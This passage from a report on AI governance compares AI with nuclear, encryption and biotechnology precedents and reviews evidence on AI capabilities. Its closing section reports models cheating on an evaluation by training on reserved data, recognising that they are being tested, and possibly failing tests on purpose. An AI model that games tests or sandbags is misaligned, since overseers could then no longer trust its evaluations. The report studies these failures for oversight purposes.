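Klyman and Piliero think a hard line between peaceful and military uses made nuclear technology easier to control, and that AI has no such line. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, disagrees that the nuclear line was clear. She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line was, which governments settled by negotiation. The physics supports her view, since a plant that has enriched uranium to 4 percent for a power station has already done about two-thirds of the work needed to reach the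 90 percent used in weapons. AI's lack of a natural boundary is therefore a smaller difference than it seems, although nuclear negotiators could at least argue over a specific enrichment percentage.

Politics also mattered. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted fewer nuclear rivals. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also gave those countries less reason to build their own bombs.

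Efforts to control nuclear weapons had drawbacks. Sharing peaceful technology helped some countries towards weapons, and India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report, concludes that the American sharing programme, Atoms for Peace, probably sped up the spread of weapons but also produced much of today's system of controls. Governments have also used force to enforce nonproliferation, most recently in 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. The treaty's unequal terms remain a grievance, and its members struggle to agree. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that their May 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, after deadlocks in 2015 and 2022.

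The treaty also did little to limit the arsenals of countries that already had nuclear weapons. SIPRI estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and expects the total to start rising after decades of decline.

### Encryption and the limits of export control

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, it was almost entirely a government activity. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, feared it would no longer be able to read them.

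According to Vermeer, the NSA tried and failed to stop public funding of cryptography research, and told an engineers' association that a symposium on the subject would break arms-export rules. After bad press and hearings in Congress, the agency tried talking to academics instead. By his account, in talks that began in 1979, the two sides agreed that some security review was legitimate. That agreement gradually broke down as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption.

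For most of the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export software only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. A computer testing a million keys a second can try them all in 13 days, and 300 such computers can do it in about an hour. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key, which software could use just as easily, would take about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long. The limit was meant to let the NSA read foreign messages, but in 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with the university's idle machines.

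In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could get both halves and listen in. Each call carried a data field that identified the chip whose key the police needed. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected this field. There are 65,536 possible checksums, so a user could keep trying false fields until one passed, then make a strongly encrypted call that the police could not unlock. Few people wanted the chip anyway, least of all foreign customers, and the government soon gave up on it.

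Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program for strong encryption called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and copies quickly reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters also published the program's code as a printed book, which US export rules did not cover, so that people abroad could scan it. Courts began to treat computer code as speech. The National Academies concluded in a 1996 report that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the export limits.

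Vermeer thinks the export controls very likely slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but the people the NSA worried about most could still get it. American companies lost sales to foreign competitors, and the weak export versions remained in use long after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites and browsers fall back on them.

Encryption had none of the features that had helped nuclear inspectors. It needed no rare material, one programmer could write it, copies cost nothing, and demand from legitimate businesses grew every year. Losing control of it turned out to be tolerable, because online commerce depends on it. A dangerous AI model might slip out of control just as easily and do much more harm. Vermeer describes encryption's security risks as probably smaller than those people fear from AI.

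### The biologists' pause and the Soviet programme

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some planned to put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 a committee of leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments. Its chairman, Paul Berg, later wrote that laboratories had "universally observed" the pause.

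In February 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work under rules that matched the precautions to the risk. Simple experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside, and the most dangerous stayed off limits. The US government soon included much of this in its guidelines.

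Vermeer attributes the success to a small community that agreed on the danger and kept to technical questions. It also helped that hardly any biotechnology companies existed yet. Most of the researchers relied on public grants, so funders could enforce the guidelines.

The next attempt to restrain genetic engineering went worse. By 2013 a tool called CRISPR had made it much easier to edit genes precisely, and in 2015 scientists called for a pause on making heritable changes to human embryos. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him. A Chinese court sent him to prison. Some scientists proposed another moratorium, but many of their colleagues opposed it. The dispute was now partly about ethics, which is harder to agree on than laboratory containment.

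The AI industry today resembles the second case more than the first. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful models. Vermeer notes that even many of the signatories ignored it. Unlike Berg's colleagues, they were competing for customers, and nobody had agreed on conditions for resuming training.

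The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox.

In 1979 a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992, two decades after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Russia had inherited the programme.

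Klyman and Piliero note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no agency to inspect or enforce it. In the game of two racing firms, this corresponds to a near-zero chance of detection, at which no penalty deters cheating. Inspection would be harder than for nuclear weapons because a vaccine factory grows microbes in the same kind of tank as a weapons factory, and a single vial is enough to start a new stock. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 because it thought inspectors would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets.

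The Soviet scientists at Asilomar joined the consensus, saying that a politically divided world could still "hold an undivided scientific community". Whether or not they knew it, their government was already building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Researchers who agree to limit their own work can't commit the states that employ them to the same limits.

### Two reviews of the precedents

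Vermeer's RAND report covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them because influential people already want to copy parts of their governance for AI, and because they differ from one another in useful ways. He asks whether each poses security or safety risks, has both civilian and military uses, is hard for new developers to enter, and involves physical things that someone can control. Nuclear technology meets all four criteria. Encryption poses risks and has military uses, but new developers can enter the field easily and there is little physical material to control. The internet had controllable hardware but no obvious security risk at the start.

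His recommendations depend on which kind of AI appears. If it is dangerous, expensive and tied to physical equipment, an international agency on the nuclear model could help. If it poses little risk, governments can leave most decisions to the private sector, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous and cheap, he prefers shared norms and trusted scientific bodies, as in genetic engineering, and cites encryption as a reason to avoid aggressive controls.

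The last recommendation is the weakest. Vermeer classifies genetic engineering as having no military use because he deliberately leaves out biological weapons, which removes the field's worst failure from the comparison. If AI becomes dangerous and cheap, the main worry will be a government or group that ignores the norms, and Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, is the best evidence of how that could happen.

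Hatz's study is a systematic review, in which the researcher sets the search method and inclusion rules in advance. Hatz searched scholarly databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, then followed up their references. The final 43 works fall into four groups: the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

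Most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. Software is harder to inspect than uranium, private companies do most AI development, and countries agree much less about the danger. Mauricio Baker is more optimistic, arguing that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early. In the race described earlier, spending on safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner, according to a model by Stafford and colleagues. The works on domestic regulation are the most hopeful. They compare AI with nuclear power stations instead of bombs, and propose that developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit before they proceed.

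Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives people concepts such as deterrence, helps them avoid plans that have failed before, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is reasonable, but the standard is easy to meet, since almost any vivid episode can help people imagine new possibilities. The review also left out works that made no recommendations for AI. That probably excluded any article that concluded only that the comparison was worthless, so the 43 works can't show how often the analogy misleads people.

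### Comparing chips, weights and uses separately

Whether AI resembles nuclear weapons or encryption depends on which part of AI is being compared, so this table covers control of chips, model weights and uses separately.

| | Scarce input | Detectable? | Easy to copy? | Civilian value | Who has it | Do old versions stay dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Usually | No | Low; moderate for reactors | Nine states | Yes |
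| **Encryption** | None | Hardly | Yes | Very high | Anyone with a computer | Yes, if the keys are long |
| **Engineered microbes** | Samples and laboratory skill | With difficulty | The microbe, yes; the skill, no | High | Thousands of laboratories | Yes |
| **AI chips** | Advanced factories and machines | In large clusters | No | Very high | Few makers, many buyers | Yes, but they fall behind |
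| **AI weights** | Compute for training, none for copying | Hardly | Yes | Very high | A few companies, or anyone once published | Depends on defences |
| **AI uses** | Access to a model | Often only after harm | Yes, by imitation | Very high | Anyone with internet access | Depends on defences |

Chips are the part of AI most like nuclear material, because in both cases the raw material is common but the ability to process it is scarce. Many countries have uranium ore, and many have the silicon that chips are made from. But one company in Taiwan, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disagrees with the comparison, arguing that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that its owners can keep others from getting. It argues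 that uranium and plutonium are physically scarce, while smugglers already move chips past export controls and Chinese companies may learn to make their own.

In one respect, a forbidden training run is easier to find than a stolen bomb core. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a weapon, and that amount takes up less than a litre and a half. A cluster of 10,000 or more chips fills a large building and draws megawatts of power.

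The advantage may not last. Physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs, while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a model. The lowest estimate Barnett cites is a threefold improvement every year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. Chips also have an enormous civilian market, which uranium enrichment never had, so businesses would resist strict limits much more.

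Once someone publishes a model's weights, they resemble encryption software. Nobody can recall the copies, and a US ban on distributing them might face the same free speech arguments. Before publication, they are more like the secret design of the atomic bomb, because their owners want to protect them and a theft can't be undone. The encryption case is therefore a strong argument against trying to recall an open-weight model, but a weak one against securing a model that is still secret. Phil Zimmermann wanted to give away his encryption program, PGP, while most leading AI companies make money by keeping their best weights to themselves.

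The last column of the table helps show how long any control has to work. AI Frontiers points out that even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI's strategic value depends on how good it is compared with other AI. This is true of hacking, where an old model loses its advantage once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find, but less true of biology. A model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus will be just as able to do so in ten years, so a delay helps only if governments use it to improve defences.

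Rules about conduct are better precedents for controlling how AI is used. Klyman and Piliero cite the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the ships. Such rules can outlast a change in technology. They work best between parties that can recognise each other's behaviour, so they are less suited to anonymous criminals using AI agents.

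### What a comparison can prove

People tend to choose the precedent that suits their conclusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed an AI agency like the IAEA, while defenders of open models prefer the open culture of the early internet. Both precedents are real, but neither side chose at random. Vermeer's selection has the same problem, because he picked cases that people were already citing.

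Successful restraint is also easy to forget. Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina and Brazil all explored or pursued nuclear weapons and then stopped, and few people now think of them as near-misses. Vermeer lists human reproductive cloning as a failure of international governance because countries could not agree on it, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person. Hidden cheating, by contrast, makes restraint look more successful than it was. Without a leak and a defector, historians might still believe that the Soviet Union complied with the Biological Weapons Convention.

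Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which Vermeer calls an unequivocal success. But that record doesn't show whether the system is safe or has been fairly lucky. If the risk had been 1 percent every year, there would still have been a 44 percent chance of getting through 81 years without such use.

A handful of cases is also too few to estimate precisely how often attempts to control a dangerous technology succeed. Even if three independent attempts had all succeeded, the true success rate could still be as low as 37 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The actual cases are not independent, because the Cold War shaped nearly all of them.

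One case can still disprove a sweeping claim. States slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but failed to slow the spread of Zimmermann's encryption program, so they can sometimes, but not always, slow the spread of a powerful technology. Neither case shows how likely they are to succeed with AI.

*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that it will and lists ten ways in which superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons. Bombs do not make plans, copy themselves or improve their own design, and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Makrehchi, by contrast, argues that societies eventually learned to govern every earlier upheaval, from the printing press to the atom bomb. That is only modest comfort, because the bomb is the only item on his list that could have destroyed civilisation,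 and it has existed for just 81 years.

The website is right that the machine itself is different, and the history of arms control would be of little use if a superintelligence escaped. Some of the other differences are less clear. The website argues that engineers can predict a nuclear weapon's power before they build it, but the American Castle Bravo test in 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. The website also contrasts the world's agreement about nuclear danger with the disagreement over AI, but Röhrlich writes that this agreement did not simply follow from Hiroshima, and that several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought the bomb's spread could not be stopped.

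The precedents also still apply to the people who would build a superintelligence, because they work for companies with buildings, bank accounts and suppliers. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves rely on this when they argue that governments could enforce a ban. The more troubling difference is how little time governments may have. They took 12 years after Hiroshima to set up the IAEA and another 11 to agree on the NPT, but by the website's estimate, powerful laptops could make an AI ban much harder to enforce within ten years.

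## What tests and experiments show about AI's abilities

How long governments have to act depends partly on what AI can already do. Tests measure this more directly than theory or history can. They are most reliable for problems whose answers a computer can check, and least reliable for long, open-ended work that only an expert can judge.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Until November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains it as the statement that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given number is always close to the standard estimate. For example, about 37.6 billion of the numbers up to a trillion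 are prime, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he found with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He published a four-page note instead of a conventional paper, along with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check.

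*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel does the checking and accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or earlier results. This makes it practical to check very long proofs. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read Alpöge's code, while one independent checker took 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

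Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but someone still has to check that it is the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The actual theorem covers only positive numbers.

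Alpöge's proof avoided this problem because experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library. The day after the release, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages had also accepted the proof. These extra checks were useful because Lean had a bug earlier in the year that could have let a false proof through. Two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

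Two other major results had already come in October. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn around. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The models found the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day.

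The other result concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether n switches can be set on or off to meet a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent must always grow in proportion to n. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a Lean proof. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, using a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found without human input.

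Hard problems remain hard despite the refutation. An exponent of n divided by its logarithm, for instance, would grow more slowly than n, but a problem with 1,000 switches would still take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far too many for any computer. The refutation mainly affects theory, because computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard.

Some AI results have been checked less thoroughly. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on 6 October, and its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Xena reports that three papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. Of 290 theorems that did come with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

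A checked proof of an open problem is about the strongest evidence of ability that any test can provide. The model can't have memorised the answer, because nobody had it, and it can't earn credit by impressing a grader. But a proof only shows what AI can do at its best. Calculating how often it succeeds would also require knowing how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. A correct proof also doesn't guarantee that people understand it. Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts that he believes results checked by Lean, a proof checker, but regards this as trust in an authority until he has studied the proof himself.

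### Puzzle games without instructions

An AI's success in mathematics might depend on having read most of what mathematicians have written. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, so that such reading would help as little as possible. The games come with no stated rules or goal (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). A player has to try things, see what changes and work out what counts as winning. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game.

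| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is the source of the September figures. The November figures come from two newsletters by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. The standard harness works the same way for all models and lets each carry forward notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

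OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the harness can affect a model's scores. In July, OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses old material so that a long game still fits in the model's input. Sol's scores tripled, and it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

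The harness explains only part of Astra's near-perfect score, although Constantin's headline gives it the credit. The weights are the same in both columns of the table, so the difference between them comes from software. But a model can't work out the rules of a game through better memory alone, and the models available in March could not have reached 99.9 percent just by remembering more of their mistakes.

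The standard setup is the fairer way to compare models, and Fable 5.2 leads on it. The adapted setup better shows the most a model can do, which is what a government worried about misuse needs to know. Even on the standard setup, the best score rose from under 1 percent to 79 percent in eight months. The ability is also spreading beyond the largest companies. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, using an open-source program that runs offline.

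Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the September result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but denied that it proved general intelligence. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. A puzzle game has a goal, even if the player isn't told what it is, and the software can detect when the player reaches it.

### Research with a score to improve

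The theory of self-improvement depends on AI being good at AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and models do one part of that research, choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The eight problems included some on selecting training data and on making models resist hostile prompts. The people and models being tested only described experiments. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code for all of them, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one data-centre chip for up to 40 hours.

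Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, without AI to help them plan, and the best attempt became the benchmark. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model got a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

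The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which would be a sixteenfold increase in a year. Final scores have grown more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023, or rising about 77 percent a year, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be real because models now reach a good solution much sooner, while the quality of their final solutions has improved less.

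Forecasts depend heavily on which trend they use. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that progress on problems for a single chip carries over to research on the huge clusters that AI companies use.

None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the experts' submissions. Most submissions from both the experts and the better AI runs combined existing methods. A 40-hour problem with a clear score probably gives neither experts nor AIs much reason to invent new ones.

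The clear score may help AI in particular. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid how they would score the work on four of the problems, the multipliers of two Claude models fell by half or slightly more. Four problems are too few to establish that the drop was real, and the experts might also have done worse with the scoring hidden. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

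### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up research at a real company, which eight test problems can't show. Staff from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

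METR's estimate relies heavily on an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the result was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

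METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic. If that is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, compared with 1.9 times with it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

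If METR is right, the feedback loop between AI and AI research has begun, but that is far from showing that the loop can sustain itself. The pace of research would also double if AI did half of the work instantly and never took over the rest, but it would then stay at that level.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but it writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment therefore deserves more weight than a company's own statement but less than a study that other researchers could repeat. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk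 Report* (2026), supports Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but concludes that the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Research without a score

Much AI research has no numerical score to improve. A researcher has to decide what evidence would answer a question, and when to abandon an approach that isn't working. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this kind of research. They gave agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the results. The answers were not online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problems.

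One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credit for renting chips. The agents could search the web, delegate work to other agents and get reviews from AI tools.

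The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to small or hand-picked data, conclusions that the evidence did not support, and prose so dense that they struggled to tell what the agent had found. In one case, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have ruled them out.

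The reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But one agent, which had planned up to 48 hours of exploration, settled on a method after five. When early experiments failed, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. AI reviewers identified many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' internal reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents still finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

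The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They repaired faulty chip servers, ran hundreds of experiments and reported their negative results honestly. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30 percent.

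Both agents' papers scored so far below the borderline that bad luck is an unlikely explanation, even though conference reviewing is partly random. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, about half of those accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. Bias is a more serious concern, because the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews and much of the supporting material so that others could judge for themselves.

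In a run with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent failed in nearly all the same ways, although it overspent where the Claude agents had underspent. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost nothing for writing the paper. The shared failures make it less likely that a quirk of one model or its software caused the poor results.

Opus 4.8 was also tested in TasteVal, where its multiplier of 0.84 made it almost as efficient as the best experts at improving a score. But it produced clearly inadequate papers when it had to decide what a good answer would look like. The comparison is rough because the tests involved different problems, but it supports the view of Kapoor and colleagues that success on checkable tasks is a poor guide to performance on open-ended ones.

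It is much less clear how long the gap will last. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on TasteVal, nearly three times Opus 4.8's score, and Kirgis and colleagues have not yet reported how the newest models do on open-ended questions. Two papers are also too few to estimate a failure rate, since an agent that could write an acceptable paper in one of every four attempts would still fail twice in a row more than half the time.

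### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not clearly beat trained people at forecasting. This is relatively easy to check, because forecasts can be compared with what later happens, and those outcomes can't have been in the model's training data.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, grades forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and a 90 percent forecast for an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. If the trend continued, AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

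Those results supported Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction at the time, but they predate the much stronger models of 2026. The prediction allows for AI to equal trained people, so AI catching up with them would not refute it.

Their prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests looks less well supported. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence them. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, Claude succeeded about 46 percent of the time and the human about 35 percent. Participants who followed bad advice lost money, so they acted against their interests in a small way.

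The human persuaders were not trained, though they earned a bonus for succeeding. The sums were small, and nobody in the quiz had reason to consult a friend or wait a day, as people might before giving away their savings. The experiment therefore casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but does not refute it.

Persuasiveness also depends on how developers train a model. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that post-training could make them up to 51 percent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study measured changes in political opinion, which people can make without giving anything up, so it offers little evidence about persuasion when people's own interests are at stake. But the results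 suggest that a trial of an ordinary chatbot can understate how persuasive a model could be if a company or government built it to persuade.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Models do well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help amateurs with dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a physical laboratory. One group could use AI models as well as the internet, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

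The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI hindering novices slightly, having no effect or helping them substantially. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't rule out a smaller benefit or show how much the models of late 2026 would help.

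### When test results mislead

Testers can understate a model's ability by giving it too little time or money. In TasteVal, an average expert attempt cost about 32 times as much as a run by Opus 5.5. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38 percent and its cost rose by 53 percent, though the uncertainty interval included no improvement.

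Safeguards can have the same effect. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to attempt one of the eight TasteVal problems, so Jaffe and Sherburn left it out of those models' results. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. A company can test its models without such limits, so it may know of abilities that outside testers can't measure.

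Narrow tasks can inflate test results, because test designers prefer problems that are quick to score and developers can train models on the same kind of problem. Models can also cheat. In TasteVal, the most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress, which every problem forbade. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine each run and confirmed its findings by hand. The auditor found no cheating in the latest models' final submissions, but they credit this partly to careful instructions, which a busy user may not write.

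A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of this in its own evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they think evaluations are increasingly hard to hide from capable models. Recognition matters most in tests of behaviour, where a model might act more carefully than it would in ordinary use. It could also affect tests of ability if a model had learned to hold back.

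Low scores are more open to deliberate deception by a model than high ones. A model could fail a biology test on purpose, but pretending would not get a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis past the checkers. Before anyone relies on a test to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the testers need evidence that the model was trying.

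## What incidents with AI systems show

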